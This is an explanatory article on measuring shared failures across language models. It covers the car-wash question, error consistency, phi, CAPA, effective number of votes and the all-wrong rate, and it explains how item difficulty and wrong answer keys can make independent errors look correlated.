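# Do different language models fail on the same ambiguous, social and multi-step questions?

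## What is a shared failure, and why look at these three kinds of task?

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to text. A model's provider is the company or laboratory that trains it and offers it to users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek are among the best known. Many users combine models from several providers, using one to check another's work, to stand in for it, or to vote with it on an answer. This helps only to the extent that the models get different questions wrong. A shared failure is a case where two or more models get the same question wrong.

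One example, which circulated online in early 2026, is a question from a user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question once to each model, allowing only "walk" or "drive" as an answer, and 42 of the 53 chose "walk". Those 42 included eight of nine Anthropic models, eleven of twelve from OpenAI, five of eight from Google, and every model from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini also recommended walking in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), which set the distance at 100 metres. Of 10,000 people given Wunderlich's two options, 71.5% correctly chose "drive".

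Newer models have since replaced most of those in the test, so the result is a poor guide to present ability, but the test is still useful for defining terms. The car-wash question is an item, which means a question or case that every model receives in the same form.

### Three kinds of overlap

The loosest kind of overlap is a shared failure, where two models get the same item wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. A stricter kind requires both to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* with error agreement, which is how often two models' wrong answers match on the items both get wrong.

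The car-wash item cannot separate a shared failure from agreement on the same wrong answer, because it has only two options and any two models that fail must pick the same one. With four options, if the right answer is B, models that answer A and C both fail but make different errors, while models that both answer A also agree on the error. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, so error agreement is interesting only when it is well above that rate. A user who sees two different wrong answers can at least tell that something is wrong, but may take two identical ones as confirmation.

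Every model in a group can also fail the same item. The share of items on which this happens is the all-wrong rate, β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, a β of about 5%. Neither a vote nor a router (a program that picks which model should answer) can produce the right answer to such an item, because no model in the group gave it.

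β depends on who is in the group. Wunderlich's 53 models did not all fail the car-wash item, but the ten from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and MiniMax did. Nor can one read β off from pairs of models. If models A and B fail one item, B and C another, and A and C a third, every pair has a shared failure and yet no item defeats all three.

A model does not always give the same answer to the same question. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, only five of the eleven models that had passed were right every time; GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Thirty-three models were never right. A single run therefore mixes consistent failures with chance ones, and two models may share a failure in one run but not in another.

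### Failure regions

Software engineers studied failures of this sort long before language models existed, and the term "failure region" comes from them. *VPP-ART* (2021), a paper on software testing, defines a program's failure region as the set of all inputs that make the program fail. The region's size is the proportion of all possible inputs that fall in it. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three shapes the region can take: a compact block, a narrow strip, and scattered points. Failing inputs often cluster, so a tester who finds one has reason to look nearby.

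In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) examined the input regions that caused certain experimental programs to fail. Because a fault often causes a failure only under special conditions, they proposed running the same program on several logically equivalent versions of its input, in the hope that some would fall outside the failure region.

Programs written by different people can have the same failure region. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch decision program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code. One recurring fault occurred when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many faulty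 programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they do not. Such programs fail on flat, obtuse triangles when the permitted radius is between the radii of the two circles. Ron and colleagues found the fault in all three programming languages they used, and in programs from more than one agent system.

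Sentences have no coordinates, so for a language model a failure region is a class of inputs that someone can describe and on which the model is wrong much more often than elsewhere. The region is shared if the same holds for several models. The car-wash item alone does not establish such a region. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 similar items. Each describes a plan that cannot work, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounds it with figures that suggest a calculation. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of items. This is decent evidence of a region, but the construction procedure favoured items that a strong model had already failed, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower.

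It is uncertain how far a region of failure extends around a known failure. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In most of the families where one of the 12 best models failed at all (61% to 85%, depending on the model), it failed on only one of the four variants. On easy questions, at least, current models' failures look more like the software tester's scattered points than a solid block.

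### Scoring, and the case for mixing providers

Scoring a test means comparing each model's answer with the answer key, the list of answers the test counts as correct. A simple program can do this when the answer is a number or a letter, but even then it can make mistakes. Chen found that an early version of the grading program had misread wordy replies, and correcting it changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

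For free-form answers, testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers, usually from other models. Kelly and colleagues gave theirs the question, the model's reply and the reference answer, and asked only whether the two answers were equivalent, so that "180 minutes" would count as "3 hours". Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own assessment of what is right, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, it passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

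The usual remedy is to take the judge from another provider. Companies differ in their staff, training data and design choices, so it seems natural to expect their models to have different weaknesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the intuition behind panels of judge models to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that a majority of independent voters, each better than chance, becomes more reliable as the group grows. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right on 97.2% of yes-or-no items. If they always fail together, the majority is right on 90%, the same as a single model.

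### The three kinds of task

Whether models fail together depends partly on what "fail" means, and this differs between tasks.

**Ambiguous items** have more than one defensible answer. Said on a Wednesday, "move the meeting to next Friday" may mean a date two days away or nine. Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference, which involves reading two sentences and deciding whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. For example, does "A man on a stage is holding a guitar" imply that a man is giving a concert? Competent readers disagree even after thinking about it, which researchers call human label variation. Kohli used items that 100 people had labelled, and counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the majority's. A few items have almost no majority. One has 49 votes for "neither", 49 for "contradicts" and 2 for "follows". An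 error on an ambiguous item is therefore often just a less popular answer, and some shared failures may be due more to the answer key than to the models.

**Social and moral items** have answers that depend on something the text leaves unstated, such as what a person believes, intends or feels, or what a norm requires. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on such items and describes several standard tests from child psychology. One uses a container with a misleading label. Suppose a closed tin marked "biscuits" holds nails, and Maria has never looked inside. A model asked what Maria expects to find should answer "biscuits". The typical error is to answer "nails", giving the tin's actual contents instead of what Maria believes is inside.

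Items about belief often have a firm answer that follows from the story, but moral items seldom do. Whether a nurse may read a colleague's medical file out of concern, for example, depends on norms of privacy and care that vary between places and people. The answer key for a moral item usually records what some group of respondents judged, so a "wrong" answer is one that disagrees with that group. Song and colleagues also cite work in which models gave contradictory moral judgements after a slight rewording, so a model's answers can be faulted for inconsistency even where no outside standard is secure.

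**Multi-step problems** are hard because they require a chain of correct steps. The answer itself is rarely disputed, and a competition math problem usually has only one. If a ball is under one of three cups and the cups swap places ten times, someone who misreads the second swap can follow the other nine perfectly and still point to the wrong cup. Small error rates therefore add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct itself completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

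Most tests of this kind score only the final answer, so two models can fail the same item for unrelated reasons. One may have misread the problem, while the other dropped a minus sign near the end. A model can also work out the right answer and then write down a different one. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, 111 of them from the smallest models, and found this in 42.

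### Why average scores do not show overlap

Published comparisons mostly report one average per model, and low averages alone don't show that models share a weakness. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the two best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed on 45.2% and 54.5% of the items. These rates add up to just under 100%, so the models could have failed on entirely different items. In that case, a user who knew which model to trust on each item would have had a nearly perfect system. The two weakest models failed on 91.2% and 87.9% of the items, so they must have both failed on at least 79%. That overlap would exist even if the models had nothing in common except being bad at the task.

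We need results for each item, not just overall error rates, to tell whether models fail on the same questions. The nine judge models in Kohli's main test had error rates between 28% and 36%, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of that excess may come from items that are hard for every model, which is a separate problem.

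High average scores can also hide shared failures. The five best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues were right 96% to 98% of the time, but in one family of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three variants wrong only 11 times in total. Failures generally clustered on one variant in other families too, though usually less strongly. In families where at least three models failed, the worst variant accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had landed on a variant at random.

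## How is the overlap between models' mistakes measured?

The most direct measure of overlap is the share of items that two models both get wrong, called the double-fault measure in older research on combining classifiers. This share is hard to interpret by itself because it depends heavily on how accurate the two models are. Most other measures correct for accuracy, and they differ in whether they count two different wrong answers to the same item as overlap.

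Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. Both fail on 12 questions, and on 9 of those they pick the same wrong option. A alone fails on 8 questions, B alone fails on another 8, and both are right on the remaining 72.

If two models each fail 20 of 100 items and their errors are independent, they would be expected to share 4 failures. They could share as many as 20 or as few as none. In general, the overlap cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates, and it cannot be less than their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of items, but the overlap could be as high as 5%, ten times as much, with no change in either model's accuracy.

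### Failing on the same items

Error consistency comes from research on vision. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to the record of which items each model got right. With a₁ and a₂ for the two accuracies:

observed agreement = share of items on which both are right or both are wrong

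expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For A and B, observed agreement is 0.84 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Error consistency is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Zero means the models' failures overlap as much as chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. The correction for chance is needed because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for example, are both right or both wrong on 82% of items.

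Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency has a simple interpretation when two models are equally accurate. A value of 0.50 is the same as if B copied A's outcome, right or wrong, on half the items and behaved independently on the rest. B would then share 12 of A's failures, 10 by copying and 2 by chance.

This interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high error consistency can be. If only one model is perfect, the value is zero however many items the other gets wrong, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. The estimate is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. With 100 items, the true value behind the 0.50 for A and B could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7.

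The phi correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones that record each model's errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and p₁₂ is the share of items both get wrong, then:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

For A and B this is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, again 0.50. The two measures are always equal when the models are equally accurate. Otherwise error consistency is closer to zero. If a third model, C, fails on 40 items, including all 20 that A fails on, φ for A and C is only 0.61 and error consistency is only 0.55. Gorbett and colleagues correct for this by dividing φ by the highest value that the two error rates allow, which gives A and C a score of 1.

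Geirhos and colleagues rejected correlation because they considered it an unsuitable measure of agreement, while Kohli prefers the correlation coefficient φ because kappa mixes dependence between errors with how common errors are. Kohli's argument is stronger when the aim is to predict how a vote will behave, since that calculation uses φ. The choice between φ and kappa makes no difference when describing how alike two equally accurate models are.

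A low φ does not guarantee few shared failures. Rearranging the formula gives:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If a user replaces B with a model that fails on 40 items but has a φ of only 0.2 with A, the expected overlap is 8 + 3.9, or about 12 items. The overlap is the same as before, but the new model is much less accurate than B.

φ and error consistency depend only on whether each model answers each item correctly, not on which wrong answer it gives. Two models that fail on exactly the same 20 items score 1 on both measures, even if they never choose the same wrong option.

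### Giving the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues use error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For A and B it is 9/12, or 0.75, against a chance rate of 0.33. If the number of options varies between questions, the chance rate is the average of 1/(options − 1). It was 0.127 in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, where most questions had ten options.

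Error agreement doesn't measure how often models fail together. Two models that share only two failures in 10,000 items, and give the same wrong answer on both, have an error agreement of 1. The estimate is also imprecise when models are accurate, because they share few failures. If two models give the same wrong answer on 9 of 12 shared failures, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.95.

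Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combine the frequency of joint failure with the match between answers. Their correlated wrong-answer agreement is the number of items on which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number on which at least one is wrong. For A and B that is 9/28, or 0.32. It splits exactly into two factors:

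correlated wrong-answer agreement = joint failure × error agreement

9/28 = 12/28 × 9/12

Joint failure is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The split is useful because the same product can arise in different ways. A pair with 9 shared failures out of 28, all with identical answers, also scores 9/28. When one model in this pair fails, the other is right more often than with A and B, but when both fail, their matching answers give the user no warning.

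Joint failure, the share of questions both models get wrong out of those at least one gets wrong, needs to be compared with chance. If two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ make mistakes independently, their joint failure is p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), which is 0.11 when both error rates are 20% but 0.82 when both are 90%.

A user with a fixed main model can measure how many of that model's errors a second model disagrees with. With A as the main model, B gives a different answer on 11 of A's 20 errors. B is right on 8 of these and wrong in a different way on 3. Disagreement therefore exposes 55% of A's errors. Gorbett and colleagues call this share coverage and define it for true-or-false claims, where two wrong answers are always the same.

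CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, modifies error consistency in two ways. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), who propose it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count two different wrong answers as disagreement, and they use the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice:

observed agreement = average over items of the sum, over options, of q₁ × q₂

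expected agreement = ā₁ā₂ + (1 − ā₁)(1 − ā₂) × average of 1/(options − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two models give an option, and ā₁ and ā₂ are their average probabilities of giving the right answer. If probabilities are unavailable, a hard-label version of CAPA can be used, which assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. With hard labels, A and B agree on 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so observed agreement is 0.81. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, so CAPA is 0.157 / 0.347, about 0.45. This is lower than the error consistency of 0.50 because CAPA counts 3 of the 12 shared failures as disagreements. On questions with only two options, hard-label CAPA and error consistency are identical.

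Comparing probabilities instead of top choices matters most when models are unsure. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although their probabilities are nearly the same. But uncertainty also lowers CAPA between identical models. If a model always spreads its probability evenly over four options, two copies of it have a CAPA of zero.

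CAPA and correlated wrong-answer agreement also have different baselines. CAPA's expected agreement assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Tieman and Markou found that different models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as that, so they estimate the chance rate from the wrong answers of other models. An assumption about how much independent models would overlap is called a null model, and the choice of null model affects how large any excess overlap looks. It has less effect on which pairs look most alike. On eight multiple-choice tests, the two measures ranked pairs of models almost identically once Tieman and Markou had corrected both for chance.

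### From pairs to groups

The effective number of votes expresses how much information a group of models carries. Kohli takes the formula from survey statistics, where it shows how much a sample is worth when its members resemble one another. Suppose that k models have the same error rate and that every pair has the same correlation φ. If each model's error has variance σ², the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

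effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A and B together count as 2/1.5, or 1.33, independent votes. Nine models with a φ of 0.5 count as 1.8. As k grows, the value approaches 1/φ, so with a φ of 0.5 it never exceeds two, however many models are added. Kohli's nine judge models had an average φ of 0.391, so they count as 2.18 votes, and adding more models with the same average φ could not raise that above about 2.6. Five of the nine already counted as 1.96 on average.

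Some pairs of models are more correlated than others. For example, a panel might contain three near-copies of one model and several unrelated ones. Kohli therefore also divided the number of models, k, by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue is 1 when the models are uncorrelated and k when they always fail together. The result was 2.16, so assuming equal correlations made little difference in that case.

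The same formula applies to repeated ratings from one model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

The effective number of votes describes variance and does not include accuracy. It also depends only on correlations between pairs of models, which is a serious limitation for groups of three or more. For two models, the error rates and φ determine the all-wrong rate β. Chen shows by example that for three models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine β.

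Take three models that are each wrong on half the items. Every pair is uncorrelated, so any two of them are both wrong on exactly a quarter. All three of the following distributions satisfy these conditions:

| Share of items on which... | β = 0 | β = 1/8 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no model fails | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| exactly one fails | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| exactly two fail | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| all three fail | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

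Cases where exactly one model fails are split equally among the three models, and cases where exactly two fail are split equally among the three pairs. In the β = 0 column, no model fails on a quarter of the items, and each pair fails together on another quarter. Each model belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong on half the items. In the β = 1/4 column, each model fails alone on a quarter of the items, and all three fail on the remaining quarter. The middle column shows what would happen if each model failed independently on half the items.

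β must lie within this range. The share of items on which no model fails is 1 − 3/2 + 3/4 − β = 1/4 − β, after correcting for items counted more than once. This share cannot be negative, so β cannot exceed 1/4. Mixtures of the two outer columns produce every value in between. Pairwise data therefore limit β to a range without determining its exact value.

The effective number of votes is three in all three distributions, but on yes-or-no items a majority vote would be right on 1/4 of the items in the first, 1/2 in the second and 3/4 in the third. Voting does worst in the first distribution, yet a perfect router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, would make no mistakes there because no item is missed by every model. In the third, the vote already does as well as a perfect router would.

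β, the share of items that every model gets wrong, cannot be calculated from pairs of models, so these items have to be counted directly, and there are often few of them. Chen's 17 such items among 330 mathematics problems give a 95% confidence interval for β of 3.0% to 8.1%. Even if a sample of 130 items contains none, β could still be close to 3%.

One can instead predict β from pairwise correlations by making an assumption about how mistakes depend on one another across three or more models. Chen tried the common assumption that a hidden continuous score determines whether each answer is right or wrong. The calculation requires the correlation between the hidden scores (the tetrachoric correlation), which averaged 0.78 on those problems, while φ averaged 0.53. With the tetrachoric correlation, the predicted β was 2.1%, less than half the 5.2% Chen observed. Mistakenly using φ gave 0.16%.

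### Free-text answers

Error consistency, φ, joint failure and β require only that each answer be marked right or wrong. Error agreement, correlated wrong-answer agreement and CAPA also require a rule for when two wrong answers are the same. On multiple-choice questions, they are the same if both models chose the same option. For mathematics, *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats answers as the same if the final results are mathematically equivalent, even if the reasoning differs.

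For answers in ordinary prose, researchers often have a language model group the replies by meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this grouping can wrongly split one answer into two groups or merge two different answers into one. Splitting makes models look more different than they are, and merging makes them look more alike. The paper cites audits that found this grouping about 94% accurate for short factual questions. Standard matching programs also have trouble with format, and often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as the same answer, according to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026).

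If a matching program missed 2 of the 9 identical answers from A and B, error agreement would fall from 0.75 to 0.58 and CAPA from 0.45 to 0.39. Error consistency would stay at 0.50, which is a good reason to report it alongside the other two when answers are in free text.

Uncertainty in grading also affects every measure. Chen had five judge models mark free-text answers to 79 science questions. β was 3.8% when only one judge had to accept an answer, 12.7% when a majority had to, and 24.1% when all five had to.

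Free text also changes what chance agreement means, because there is no fixed list of wrong options. Goel and colleagues suggest setting the chance that two independent models give the same wrong answer to zero, which would raise CAPA for A and B to 0.47. Zero is probably too low for arithmetic, where one common slip can lead many solvers to the same wrong number. Tieman and Markou regard CAPA as undefined for numerical answers.

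When numerical answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, one can correlate the sizes of their errors. Kim and colleagues did this for models that rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, measuring each error as the model's rating minus a human rating. A few extreme items can dominate such a correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of quantities, and their average errors per item correlated at 0.83 across pairs of models. Methods that limit the influence of extreme items reduced the correlation to 0.64–0.67, which is still high.

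### Repeated runs

Because answers vary from run to run, Tieman and Markou ran each model five times per item and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, which gives 25 pairings. Suppose one model answers correctly three times and gives the wrong answer "12" twice, while another answers correctly once and gives "12" four times. Both models give "12" in 8 of the 25 pairings, but comparing only their most frequent answers would show no shared failure.

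Random variation between runs pulls correlations towards zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' results, or how closely each model's item-by-item results from one set of runs match those from another. If both are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.3. Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂) undoes this effect, but the correction assumes that the noise in the two sets of results is independent, and it fails when reliability is close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a comparison of two scores for image data in which the corrected correlation exceeded 1, an impossible value, in 70 of 100 classes.

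Whether to correct for chance failures depends on the purpose. The uncorrected figure is the relevant one for someone who will run each model once, because a chance failure does as much damage as a consistent one. The corrected figure is better for finding out whether two models struggle with the same items.

β is especially sensitive to the number of runs. If ten models each fail an item 90% of the time, independently from run to run, all ten will fail it in a single run only 35% of the time. Such an item may or may not count towards β, although every model finds it very hard. Studies that report β should therefore state how many runs they used and whether one correct run was enough.

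### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the user wants from a second model, or from a group:

| Question | Suitable measure | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Can one model stand in when the other fails? | Joint failure | 12/28 = 0.43 |
| Will a wrong answer pass because the other model repeats it? | Correlated wrong-answer agreement | 9/28 = 0.32 |
| When both fail, do they make the same mistake? | Error agreement | 9/12 = 0.75 |
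| Do they fail on the same items more than their accuracies explain? | Error consistency or φ | 0.50 |
| Are their answers, right and wrong, more alike than their accuracies explain? | CAPA (hard labels) | 0.45 |
| How much independent information does a panel carry? | Effective number of votes | 1.33 |
| What share of items is beyond any vote or router? | All-wrong rate β | 0.12 |

For a vote, the effective number of votes is best read together with error agreement. On questions with many options, wrong votes win only if they are for the same answer, so φ overstates the harm when models fail on the same questions but give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues urge researchers to publish models' answers to each question along with their scores, so that others can calculate such measures.

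## Can hard or faulty questions explain the shared mistakes?

Models can fail on the same questions without sharing a weakness. If some questions are harder than others, even unrelated models will fail mostly on the hard ones. If the answer key is wrong, or the grading program parses correct replies incorrectly, every model that answers the affected question correctly is marked wrong.

### How difficulty makes failures coincide

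Eckhardt and Lee worked out the effect of difficulty in 1985, for programs that separate teams write from one specification. Let θ be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on a given input. On any single input, two teams that never communicate fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

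The two programs fail together at least as often as their failure rates alone would predict, because the variance in difficulty across inputs cannot be negative. They fail together more often than that whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose θ, the chance that a model fails an item, is 0.02 for half the items in a test and 0.38 for the other half. Models fail independently on each item. The mean of θ is 0.20, so a user who ignores difficulty expects two models to fail together on 4% of the items. The true figure is (0.0004 + 0.1444)/2, or about 7.2%. When one model fails, the other fails 36% of the time instead of 20%. On yes-or-no items, a majority of three such models is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 10% if all items were equally hard.

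If difficulty alone links the errors of two equally accurate models, their phi correlation φ is the variance of θ divided by (mean θ)(1 − mean θ), which is 0.20 in this example. Kohli's nine judge models had an average φ of 0.391 and error rates around 32%. Difficulty alone would produce that φ if θ had a standard deviation of 0.29, for instance if θ were 0.03 for half the items and 0.61 for the other half. With that split, all nine models would fail on about 6 items in 1,000, whereas Kohli counted 51. But a beta distribution with the same mean and variance, which has many easy items and a few nearly impossible ones, would give about 46. Difficulty could therefore account for both of Kohli's figures, although the calculation does not show that it did.

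Systems built in different ways need not find the same inputs hard. If θ differs between systems A and B, then:

probability that both fail = (mean θ for A)(mean θ for B) + covariance of the two θs

Suppose instead that the half of the items A finds easy is the half B finds hard. On every item, one model then has a 0.02 chance of failing and the other a 0.38 chance, so both fail on about 0.008 of the items, far below the 0.04 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues credit Littlewood and Miller with extending Eckhardt and Lee's analysis and arguing that varied development methods can make a multi-version system more reliable. The case for mixing providers depends on a low covariance between the models' chances of failing across items.

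Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested whether programs written by students at two universities failed independently. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 trial cases before it ran on a million random ones. The programs failed together significantly more often than their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

This result rules out independence, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, but it doesn't explain why θ was high for some inputs. Later work by the same team traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations. Coding agents failed together in a similar way when Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment. The geometry may simply be intricate, or the students may have learned the same flawed method. A shared misconception would also raise θ, because θ is the failure rate of a particular population of programmers.

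### Adjusting for difficulty

Error consistency, φ and CAPA all compare models' overlap with the overlap their accuracies predict, without accounting for question difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined how such comparisons change when the null model includes difficulty. Monoculture here means that models agree more than independent ones would. They used two leaderboards, HELM and one from Hugging Face. HELM had results for 72 models, including the GPT and Claude families, on 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The Hugging Face leaderboard had results for 451 models, most of which anyone can download, on 11,994 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro, which usually has ten options.

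Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It assigns an ability to each test-taker and two numbers, a and d, to each item:

probability of a right answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Easier items have a higher d, and a, the discrimination, measures how strongly success depends on ability. On an item with a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 84% chance of success if d is 0 and 16% if d is −2. A fitting program chooses all the abilities and each item's a and d together, so that the resulting probabilities match the observed results as closely as possible.

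Jo and colleagues then subtracted each fitted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated these differences, called residuals, between models. Suppose two models fail an item that each had a 10% chance of getting right. Both residuals are −0.1, and their product of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the correlation. If each had a 90% chance, the residuals are −0.9 and the product is 0.81. Joint failures therefore count much more on easy items than on hard ones.

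When d was the same for every item, the correlations were slightly higher than those from the methods of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. When d varied by item, the correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. So a large part of the excess overlap measured in earlier work could occur even if the models were independent, because the questions differ in difficulty.

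This result does not prove that the models' errors are independent, partly because the main analysis treated every combination of a question and an answer option as a separate item with its own a and d. HELM had 56,168 such items. If most models choose the same wrong option, the analysis estimates that option to be hard to reject. It therefore attributes the shared mistake to the question, although the models may have chosen that option because of something they learned in common.

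The choice of models also matters, because an item's estimated difficulty depends on which models are used to estimate it. When Jo and colleagues fitted the HELM data for OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training, the residual correlations between those models fell to noise. The fit had classed the items they all failed as very hard and the items they all passed as very easy, so estimated difficulty accounted for all the overlap in their results. As Jo and colleagues added models from other providers, some of these passed items that OpenAI's had failed. The estimated difficulties became less extreme, and the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared.

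The same thing happened with models that Jo and colleagues had trained themselves, 57 simple ones that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and were likely to make similar errors. Analysed alone, the forests looked unrelated. They looked correlated once the pool also included other kinds of model and, finally, 25 artificial models whose errors were random. A pool of very similar models can therefore look independent because it contains no models that behave differently.

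### Why statistics alone cannot settle it

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint success and failure, however strong the overlap, there is a null model in which the language models are independent that reproduces the pattern exactly.

The proof assigns each item a hidden type, with one type for every possible combination of results, so the type determines what every model does. Results don't vary within a type, which makes the models trivially independent there. If two models each get 80 of 100 questions right and share 12 failures, four types are enough: 72 questions that both get right, 8 that only the first fails, 8 that only the second fails, and 12 that both fail. These types fully account for the models' error consistency of 0.50, but we learn nothing about either model from them.

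No analyst would use that null model, but realistic null models become more like it as they gain parameters. When Jo and colleagues modelled each language model as having several abilities instead of one, the residual correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero as they added abilities. More varied language models and items help by narrowing the range of parameter values that fit the data almost equally well, but they don't determine how many abilities to allow.

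That decision depends on what the extra abilities represent. Jo and colleagues fitted two abilities per model and found that, on HELM, the two fell along a single line that followed overall accuracy. One ability therefore describes these models well, but the models may be independent, or they may all be too alike for a second dimension to show. Jo and colleagues don't determine which.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters corresponded to the models' contributors and families, not to specialisation in particular subjects. A null model with two abilities would therefore count the effect of common origin as a difference in ability, even though that effect is part of what the researchers were looking for. They kept the null model with one ability and concluded that some real dependence remains. This seems the right choice,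 but the result is evidence mainly about downloadable models from related families, and it provides little evidence about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Wrong keys

In an item response theory analysis, a question with a wrong answer key can look like a very hard question, because nearly every model fails both. MMLU, the source of the HELM questions, has many wrongly keyed questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

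A few wrong answer keys can make independent errors look substantially correlated. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and each is truly wrong on 10% of them, independently of the other. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, both models are marked wrong on all of these, ignoring the rare case where a model's mistake matches the key. Each model's measured error rate is then 14.5%, and both fail on 6% of the questions, compared with 1% if every key were right. φ is 0.31 even though the models' true errors are independent. Error agreement is about 0.74, because both models usually give the same correct answer on the wrongly keyed questions.

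The distortion grows as models improve. If the two models' true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, φ rises from 0.31 to 0.71, because mistakes in the answer key now cause most of the recorded errors. Strong models can therefore look more alike than weak ones for this reason alone.

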